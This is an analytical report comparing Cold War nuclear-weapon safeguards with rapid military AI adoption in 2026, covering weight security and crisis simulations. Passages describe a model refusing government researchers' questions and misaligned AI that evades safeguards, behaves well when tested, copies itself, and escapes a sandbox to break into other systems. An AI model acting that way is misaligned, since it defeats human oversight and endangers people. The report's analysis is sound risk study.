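A government wants its nuclear weapons always to explode when it gives the order and never at any other time. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) says Schlosser states this problem elegantly and notes that the two aims can conflict. Any lock or switch that prevents a mistaken explosion might also fail and stop the weapon from exploding when ordered.

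In early bombs, the nuclear material stayed in a separate capsule until crews armed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, in which high explosive always surrounded the nuclear material. They were ready for immediate use, but a crash or fire could now scatter plutonium or, at worst, cause a nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation "negligible".

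Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that worked on the weapons' electrical and safety systems, were less confident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson. He put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, with no human error, at one in a hundred million, but he worried about careless, overzealous or psychotic people. He thought the need for readiness made absolute safety impossible, and that an accident might even look like the start of a war.

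### Bombers on airborne alert

Through most of the 1960s, the US Air Force kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with nuclear bombs on board, so that part of the force could strike back if a surprise attack destroyed the bombers on the ground.

On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out a safety pin that the crew should have controlled. One bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its generator started, its parachute opened, its timer ran, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. Only a switch still set to "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers quoted by Wellerstein said that switches of this kind had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents.

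Sandia's Parker Jones later noted that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. But readiness and safety did not always conflict. The cords that pulled out the pins let the crew arm the bombs from the cockpit. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, had wanted to remove the cords two years earlier because he thought another arrangement would work better in combat.

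In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, killing seven people. Plutonium contaminated the area, and one hydrogen bomb was lost on the seabed for several months. In January 1968 another B-52, which had been keeping watch on the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan points out that if such a bomber had crashed into the base and cut off the radar, commanders in the United States might have thought an attack had begun.

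The Pentagon stopped the flights after the Thule crash, seven years after the one at Goldsboro. According to a 1980 White House background note published by the National Security Archive, warning systems had become good enough to get bombers off the ground in time. The United States had removed the danger of crashes partly by relying more on those warnings.

### Permission to launch without the president

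A first strike might also have killed the president or cut communications before he could order retaliation. From the mid-1950s, Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave top commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) collects records showing that the permission covered major attacks when commanders could not reach the president in time. It did not clearly exclude conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have answered a tank invasion with nuclear weapons.

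Eisenhower knew this was risky. He repeatedly tightened the wording to keep anyone from claiming the authority through accident or misinformation, and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. But Admiral Harry Felt, whose Pacific headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of every day, gave similar permission to officers below him.

Until October 1968, US instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him the old orders had been "dangerous". Under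 the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

The National Security Archive notes that presidents gave advance permission partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange. Supporters could say that it made a first strike less tempting, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. But Washington did not advertise the policy. In September 1964 Johnson said in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows that his adviser McGeorge Bundy was briefing him that month on the latitude commanders had. The policy could deter the Soviet Union only if Soviet leaders suspected that Johnson was not telling the truth.

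### Launch on warning

Missiles in silos are easy to find and hard to move. Under a policy of launch on warning, the United States could fire them after its sensors detected an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrived. Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1970 that this would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. By 1975, RAND estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to fire.

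Launch on warning had strong critics inside the government. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, said he would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive. William Odom, a military aide in Carter's White House, thought the warning systems weren't good enough and that the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. Unlike bombers, missiles could not be recalled if a warning proved false.

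On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later the CIA director, who wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of an all-out attack. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned that the news was false. Kimball (2019) dates the call to Brzezinski to June 1980.

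Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Brown told Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) that staff noticed anomalies within a minute and ruled out an attack within six, and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. Brown's account is the closest to the event, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

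In June 1980, a computer that normally reported "000" incoming missiles began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House document, records that bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and that some did so again three days later. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defence Secretary Harold Brown admitted that engineers could not make it fail again. He warned President Carter to expect more false alerts, but insisted that human checks would prevent anything irreversible. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

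In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said he judged the alarm false because there were only a few missiles and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, so his superiors might still have spotted the mistake if he had reported an attack. But it was a bad time for a mistake because, according to the National Security Archive (2018), senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use NATO exercises that autumn as cover for a first strike.

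The policy has outlasted the Cold War. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the high alert it depends on, but neither ended it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went further towards automation. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if a strike had killed Soviet leaders and destroyed their command centres. If certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and no contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

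Perimeter could have made leaders less likely to fire at the first warning if they were sure of retaliation. But it gave a handful of officers enormous responsibility when they might have little idea of what had happened. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy about so much automation. Moscow did not announce the system, which made it less useful as a deterrent. The National Security Archive said in 2012 that Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, but that only Russian records could settle its history.

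### Safety findings behind classification

Secrecy protected weapon designs from rivals, but it also kept people from learning about dangers they might have reduced. In 1958 Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reassured the British prime minister about weapon safety without knowing about the new sealed-pit design. Carlson had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services and recommended a regular channel for reports to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command felt unable to discuss advance launch permission.

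The best-documented case comes from William Stevens, who worked on weapons safety at Sandia for about 30 years. Officials released his history of that work 21 years after he wrote it, and the National Security Archive (2022) summarises it. In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly stalled. When Sandia staff showed officials a board of parts damaged by fire and crushing, some of the officials were furious.

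In the 1980s officials also avoided questions about the warhead on a missile carried by B-52s. The barriers to discussing them weakened after Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

Openness can be dangerous too. Stevens himself feared that detailed training manuals would teach a malicious insider how to set off a weapon, and he recommended removing unnecessary details and giving fewer people access. These limits would keep firing instructions from soldiers who don't need them, unlike secrecy that keeps accident reports from engineers who could fix the fault.

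### Safer weapons and the reasons for resistance

Several changes reduced the danger while leaving the United States able to retaliate.

| Change | How it helped | Cost to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks | Crews could not arm a weapon without a code | The code had to arrive in time |
| Second cockpit switch | Two people had to agree to release a bomb | An extra step |
| Sensors that completed arming only in flight | Handling errors on the ground were less likely to arm a weapon | Another part that could fail |
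| Less sensitive explosives | A crash or fire was less likely to scatter plutonium | Heavier, bulkier weapons |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Leaders could explain an accident quickly | None |
| End of airborne alert, 1968 | Routine patrols no longer carried bombs that could fall in a crash | More reliance on warning |

The American and Soviet governments set up the hotline, a teletype link, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage, but it did not guarantee good communication. After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained through his ambassador that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". The American government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, language that a State Department adviser thought insulting.

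Coded locks grew out of a worry that someone might, without permission, use American nuclear weapons deployed overseas. A 1961 Sandia report recommended them, along with a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in NATO countries.

Officers who resisted such changes often had a military reason. A failed lock or sensor, or a lost code, could leave them without a usable weapon in war. The Navy used a removable part to control some weapons on ships, but this was impractical for submarine missiles because it would have delayed launch. Pride was also a reason for resistance. When Sandia managers told the Air Force that their new sensors were "goofproofers", officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off.

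The most famous story of resistance to unlock codes is disputed. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared delay more than an unauthorised launch. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair's account deserves weight because he served as a Minuteman officer in the early 1970s, but the public record does not settle the question.

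### Good luck or good safeguards

Defenders of the Cold War posture can point out that the Soviet Union never launched a first strike and that no accident ever caused a nuclear detonation. Brown told Carter after the 1979 alarm that the system corrected errors before they cascaded dangerously. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War* uses the Senate committee's report to make a similar argument.

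The clean record does not show that the risk was small. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 2 per cent a year, there would still have been a 40 per cent chance of getting through 45 years without one:

0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.40

After the 1960s accidents, safety officials set a much stricter limit on the risk of accidental detonation, of one in a million a year for the whole arsenal. But in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate the chance of a detonation in some accidents. Senior officials decided that because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to study the problem further and replace weapons gradually.

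The measures may still have been necessary. It is hard to know whether a Soviet leader would have attacked if no bombers had been in the air. No attack came after the flights stopped in 1968, but by then the United States had many more missiles in silos and submarines that could do the bombers' job, which probably made airborne alert much easier to give up.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tests two theories about dangerous technology on nuclear cases including the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the crash at Thule. Normal accident theory holds that accidents in complex systems are rare but inevitable, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. High reliability theory holds that good organisations can prevent serious accidents, and emphasises backups, training, learning from near misses, and letting people close to a problem act quickly (*High reliability organizations*,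 2019). Its supporters cite American aircraft carriers as proof, according to a review of Sagan's book (*BOOK REVIEWS The Limits of Safety*). Sagan finds more support for normal accident theory.

The Goldsboro crash fits both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. A backup switch prevented a disaster, as a reliability theorist would hope, but the crash had defeated the other three safeguards at once. Backups and checks can also cause trouble. The software behind the 1979 alarm, for example, was there to test the warning computers. After such failures, organisations tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the lessons of reliable organisations apply widely to complex, high-risk systems.

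### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case supports the main worry about popular AI measures and suggests a way to judge them. McNamara wanted enough missiles to survive an attack, so that no president would have to fire them within minutes. The Air Force could stop flying armed bombers once other forces could retaliate. An official considering a risky AI measure could ask what it protects, and whether a slower or more easily controlled measure would protect the same thing equally well.

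Misaligned AI is also harder to manage than a nuclear weapon because it might look for ways around its safeguards, behave well during an inspection in order to do harm later, or copy itself to another computer. A warhead has no goals, so engineers can treat most of its failures as chance or human error. If each of four safeguards fails once in 100 accidents, and the failures are independent, all four should fail together once in 100 million accidents. The Goldsboro crash showed that one cause can defeat several safeguards together. A misaligned AI system might defeat them deliberately, so adding more safeguards of the same kind would give much less protection than this calculation suggests.

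Nuclear weapons can also deter attacks while locked away, but an AI system is useful only when it is running. A nuclear accident was most dangerous when people might mistake it for a rival's attack, while a misaligned AI system could be dangerous even without rivals. Ending hostility between the United States and China would therefore remove less of the danger from AI than from nuclear weapons.

In some respects, AI should be easier to make safe than nuclear weapons. Developers can test an AI system thousands of times, while Sandia could not repeatedly crash bombers to learn which switches would hold. Many AI failures also do limited harm, so companies can learn from them, whereas a single accidental hydrogen bomb explosion would have been a catastrophe. But testing is less useful if a capable system can tell that it is being tested, and these advantages would help little if safety findings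 took as long to reach decision-makers as Sandia's did. Cheney's order came 16 years after the laboratory's warning about the seven weapons, and AI developers may not have that much time.

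## Rapid adoption of AI by the military

During the Cold War, the American armed forces could take more than a decade to change how they handled a weapon after a safety finding. The Pentagon now wants the newest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. This speed could help the United States deter or defeat a rival, but it also opens weapons, secrets and networks to systems that nobody fully understands. The potential harm depends largely on which jobs the armed forces give to AI and whether people could undo its mistakes.

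### The strategy of January 2026

The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War. In a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". His orders included the following:

- Vendors must be able to supply their latest models within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they buy AI.
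- One project will give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, at every level of secrecy.
- Another will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.
- The department's chief digital and AI office can direct the release of any of its data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Officials who refuse the office's requests must justify themselves within seven days.
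- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law.
- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI must allow "any lawful use".

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, so he may have meant either that AI pursues the right goals or that offices agree with one another. He wanted to field systems before resolving doubts about alignment in either sense. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* he called such barriers "operational risks". He asked for monthly figures on the speed of deployment but not on errors or accidents.

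The board cannot waive the laws of war or the tests that Congress requires. But it might be able to waive parts of a Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, because the directive is department policy and not law.

### The Chinese programme

China is also preparing to fight with AI, but outsiders know less about its progress. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had released for anyone to download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says China wants Nvidia chips for military AI.

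Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists meeting stressed China's "AI Plus" policy, which spreads AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries. They thought cheap, widely used systems that were "good enough" could matter more than the best model. If the Chinese army takes the same approach, it could gain an advantage on the battlefield without having the most advanced models, and American efforts to build stronger models would not prevent it.

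Hegseth's memo says that the United States already leads in military AI. If he is right, the Pentagon has some time for testing. If China is ahead in putting AI to use, waiting is riskier. Neither government publishes enough to show which country is ahead, and participants at the Federation's meeting warned that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military's terms of use were looser than the public's. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to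 enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of its models. The company dropped most of its limits but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance, writing that AI can assemble scattered, harmless records into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

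Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Shortly before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

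The courts have split over the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law behind this designation as not requiring a hostile motive. The judges relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and says that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

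The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader ban (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to Anthropic's request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

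Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the facts.

### From access to dependence

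A misaligned AI system can do little damage without access to other computers, but military use gives it that access. Hegseth's agents are supposed to help run battles, and his data rules make it harder for offices to withhold files from them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to isolate them, and a military network would hold much more dangerous tools.

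Secrecy makes an AI system harder to monitor. Participants at the Federation's meeting thought that the risk of losing control grows when advanced AI runs on computers that outsiders can hardly audit. The military version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects military secrets but leaves only the department able to notice if the model misbehaves.

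Enemies could exploit the same access. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) warn that commercial models give attackers new ways to alter a military system's data or the model itself. A hasty rollout could therefore help both China and a misaligned system.

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up automated warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. An officer with seconds to approve a strike may accept the machine's recommendation. Elise Annett and James Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, see the Pentagon's plan to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified networks as a shift in who makes decisions (*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

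Errors can also build up when one system feeds another. Khlaaf and West describe how Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. Another algorithm used nearby phone signals to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones. Suppose that a strike depends on five AI systems in a row, each correct 95 per cent of the time, and that nobody catches their mistakes. All five would be correct only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

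Commanders may then find that they can't do without the system. Hegseth announced an immediate ban on Anthropic but allowed the company to keep serving his department for up to six months, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

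If the armed forces could not immediately drop a product they had called a security risk, they would probably be even slower to switch off a system that had shown only ambiguous signs of misalignment. Hegseth's memo partly addresses this problem by requiring military systems to be built from parts that the department can replace quickly. That makes it easier to replace one model with another, but it does not make it easier to fight without AI models.

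Developers also see what happens to companies that insist on limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Mondaq reports that the appeals court thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could no longer alter the model. That reasoning might make a developer hesitate to train a model to stop and ask a person before it helps with a strike. The penalty did not ruin Anthropic, however. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it also raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November.

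The Pentagon can reasonably reply that a model that refuses an order during an operation could cost lives, and that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. One of the appeals judges called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But uncertainty is not unique to Anthropic's models, so if it is a reason to exclude Claude, it is also a reason to be careful with the models that replace it.

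### Safety thresholds

Engineers normally decide how often a critical system may fail before they ask whether it is safe. Khlaaf and West trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of ordinary life, and a target 10,000 times lower. He thought engineers should measure risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept.

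Khlaaf and West argue that the armed forces have abandoned this order with AI. Nobody has set a failure rate that a military AI model must meet. Instead, officials rely on general tests of what a model can do and on "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Neither shows that a model is safe for a particular job, just as an aviation regulator could not certify a "generic" vehicle. The Pentagon replaced Task Force Lima, which was supposed to create a way of evaluating these models, with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

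As an example of proper thresholds, they cite safety integrity levels, which grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's chance of failing is at most *p* takes about 3/*p* tests without a failure. The last column applies that formula to the worst failure rate each level allows.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Failure-free tests required |
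|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 30,000 |

To reach level 4 within Hegseth's 30 days, testers would have to run 1,000 realistic trials a day without a failure, and start again with each new model. Computers could run that many trials using questions on a screen, but no army could stage that many field exercises. The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in war, but some models can recognise when they are being tested.

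A model does not have to reach level 4 by itself if a person checks its work. If it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 cases and a reviewer catches 99 per cent of these, one gets through in every 10,000 cases. But if the reviewer is rushed and catches only half, one gets through in every 200. Shorter decision times can let through 50 times as many dangerous mistakes, even if the model stays the same.

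Khlaaf and West consider talk of existential risk from AI speculative, and accuse AI laboratories and safety groups of using it, along with the idea of a race with China, to justify lower standards. Their doubts about what AI can do date from April 2025, before the events of 2026 showed what agents could do to other people's computers. But they want a maximum failure rate set for each use, and systems kept out of that use until they meet it, which would also suit someone who fears misalignment. They would not be satisfied with Anthropic's limits, because they don't want companies to decide which risks are acceptable.

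### Human control of nuclear launch

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement the same year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not parties to these statements. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. Automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system came close to automating launch.

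The promises also have gaps. Biden and Xi's agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could honour it while AI filtered the warning data, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted the options. A president with a few minutes to act on such advice would have formal control but little chance to question it. The 2022 wording also covers actions that inform the decision, but it does not define which of them are "critical". Neither promise lets one government inspect another's command system, and a later leader could drop either one. Hegseth's public memo does not explicitly include nuclear command in the rush or exempt it.

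Rendall and colleagues grant that AI might make more rational decisions than frightened people. But they worry that an AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp intuitively, repeat the biases of its trainers, or be tricked by an enemy. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to treat the other side as purely rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

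### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave as leaders or advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also behaved much the same whether researchers told them to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

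Newer studies have not removed the concern. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice seven models gave in 400 expert-written scenarios. Some models recommended escalation much more often than others, and models often suggested less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An American commander and a Chinese one might therefore get different advice from the same system in the same situation.

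Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply as a deadline approached. This is a concern because real crises have deadlines, and faster AI systems on both sides would shorten them.

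These results are a poor forecast of what AI would do in a war. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, no lives were at stake, and a player in a game has less reason to fear nuclear weapons than a real leader. The studies also tested the models' judgment, not whether they would obey orders. A model that recommends a nuclear strike because it is playing to win is giving dangerous advice, but it is not escaping control. The results still give armed forces a reason to test a model for each kind of decision, since the same system can be cautious in one setting and reckless in another.

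### The case for speed

Supporters of rapid adoption think an enemy is less likely to attack an army that uses AI well. Despite his objections, Amodei calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. If a better-equipped opponent can find and strike targets first, caution will get soldiers killed and perhaps lose the war. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

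A second argument is that early use exposes faults while the stakes are low. Hegseth wants operators to try new systems and report back within days, so that "failure accelerates learning". This is a good reason to use AI early in offices and exercises. An armed force that avoided AI until a war began would have to learn the technology's weaknesses in combat, and might then hand too much over to it too quickly. The argument is stronger for ordinary errors that people notice than for a system that hides its faults. It also holds only if someone records the failures and has the authority to act on them.

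Some fast adoption would help whether the main threat is China or misaligned AI, especially in cyberdefence. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as calling Mythos, an Anthropic model, "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and fix software weaknesses. The government was handling Mythos separately from the dispute over Claude. But such a model would need deep access to the networks it protects.

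### Uses that people can and cannot reverse

Participants at the Federation's meeting said that before modern AI, the government would never have fielded unreliable weapons, and that it should hold AI to a similar standard. That standard still allows the military to adopt AI quickly where a failure would do little harm. The table is an inference from the evidence above.

| Use | Can people undo a mistake? | If China is the main threat | If misaligned AI is the main threat |
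|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and office work | Usually | Adopt quickly | Adopt with narrow permissions |
| Cyberdefence | Often, from backups | Adopt quickly | Adopt, but monitor closely |
| Intelligence analysis | Until someone acts on it | Adopt quickly | Adopt if analysts can check the sources |
| Targeting | No | Adopt after realistic tests | Give a person the time and authority to refuse |
| Nuclear command | No | Little to gain | Keep AI out of decisions and never rely on it alone for warning |

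The job an AI system does can be a misleading guide to how dangerous it is. A logistics agent with passwords to many networks might be more dangerous than a targeting program on a single drone with no radio link. A mistaken delivery is easy to correct, but it is hard to fix a supply system once no staff know how to run it by hand. Officials would do better to classify AI systems by what they can access and how long a unit could work without them.

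Preparing for rivalry with China and guarding against misaligned AI conflict most over targeting. Human review of every strike may be too slow against a swarm of drones, and the enemy may not require it. Autonomous weapons that shoot down incoming missiles are easier to justify, because there is no time for a human decision and they usually destroy only other machines. Commanders could also approve an area, a type of target and a time limit in advance, which keeps some human control without requiring a decision on each shot. This would still depend on a reliable way to call the weapons back.

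Nuclear command is the easiest place for militaries to hold back on AI. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike does not need to decide within minutes, so it gains almost nothing from a faster machine. The argument is weaker for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy in one attack, because such a state has the most to gain from automation. Its rivals would make everyone safer by not threatening its ability to strike back.

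## Secrecy around laboratories

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to "lock down the labs". The phrase covers two policies that a laboratory can adopt separately. One is to protect model weights so that nobody else can copy a system, and the other is to hide what systems can do and how they misbehave. Protecting weights helps whether the main threat is China or misaligned AI, but hiding misbehaviour can keep people from noticing that they are losing control.

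### Security levels for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids almost all the cost of making it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and under half a cent for generating about 750 words with such a model. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose head co-wrote the report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 distinct ways to attack. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

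| Level | Attackers | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals | Multifactor logins; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
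| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when serving users; eight layers |

RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that SL5, their highest security level, was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Their experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined state.

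They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave a data centre, and a rough calculation shows why. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and its data centre can send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights would take about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. But the same limit would allow only about 200 answers a second, at 750 words each, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. The measure suits a model used only for a company's own research much better than one with millions of customers.

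### Where companies stood in 2026

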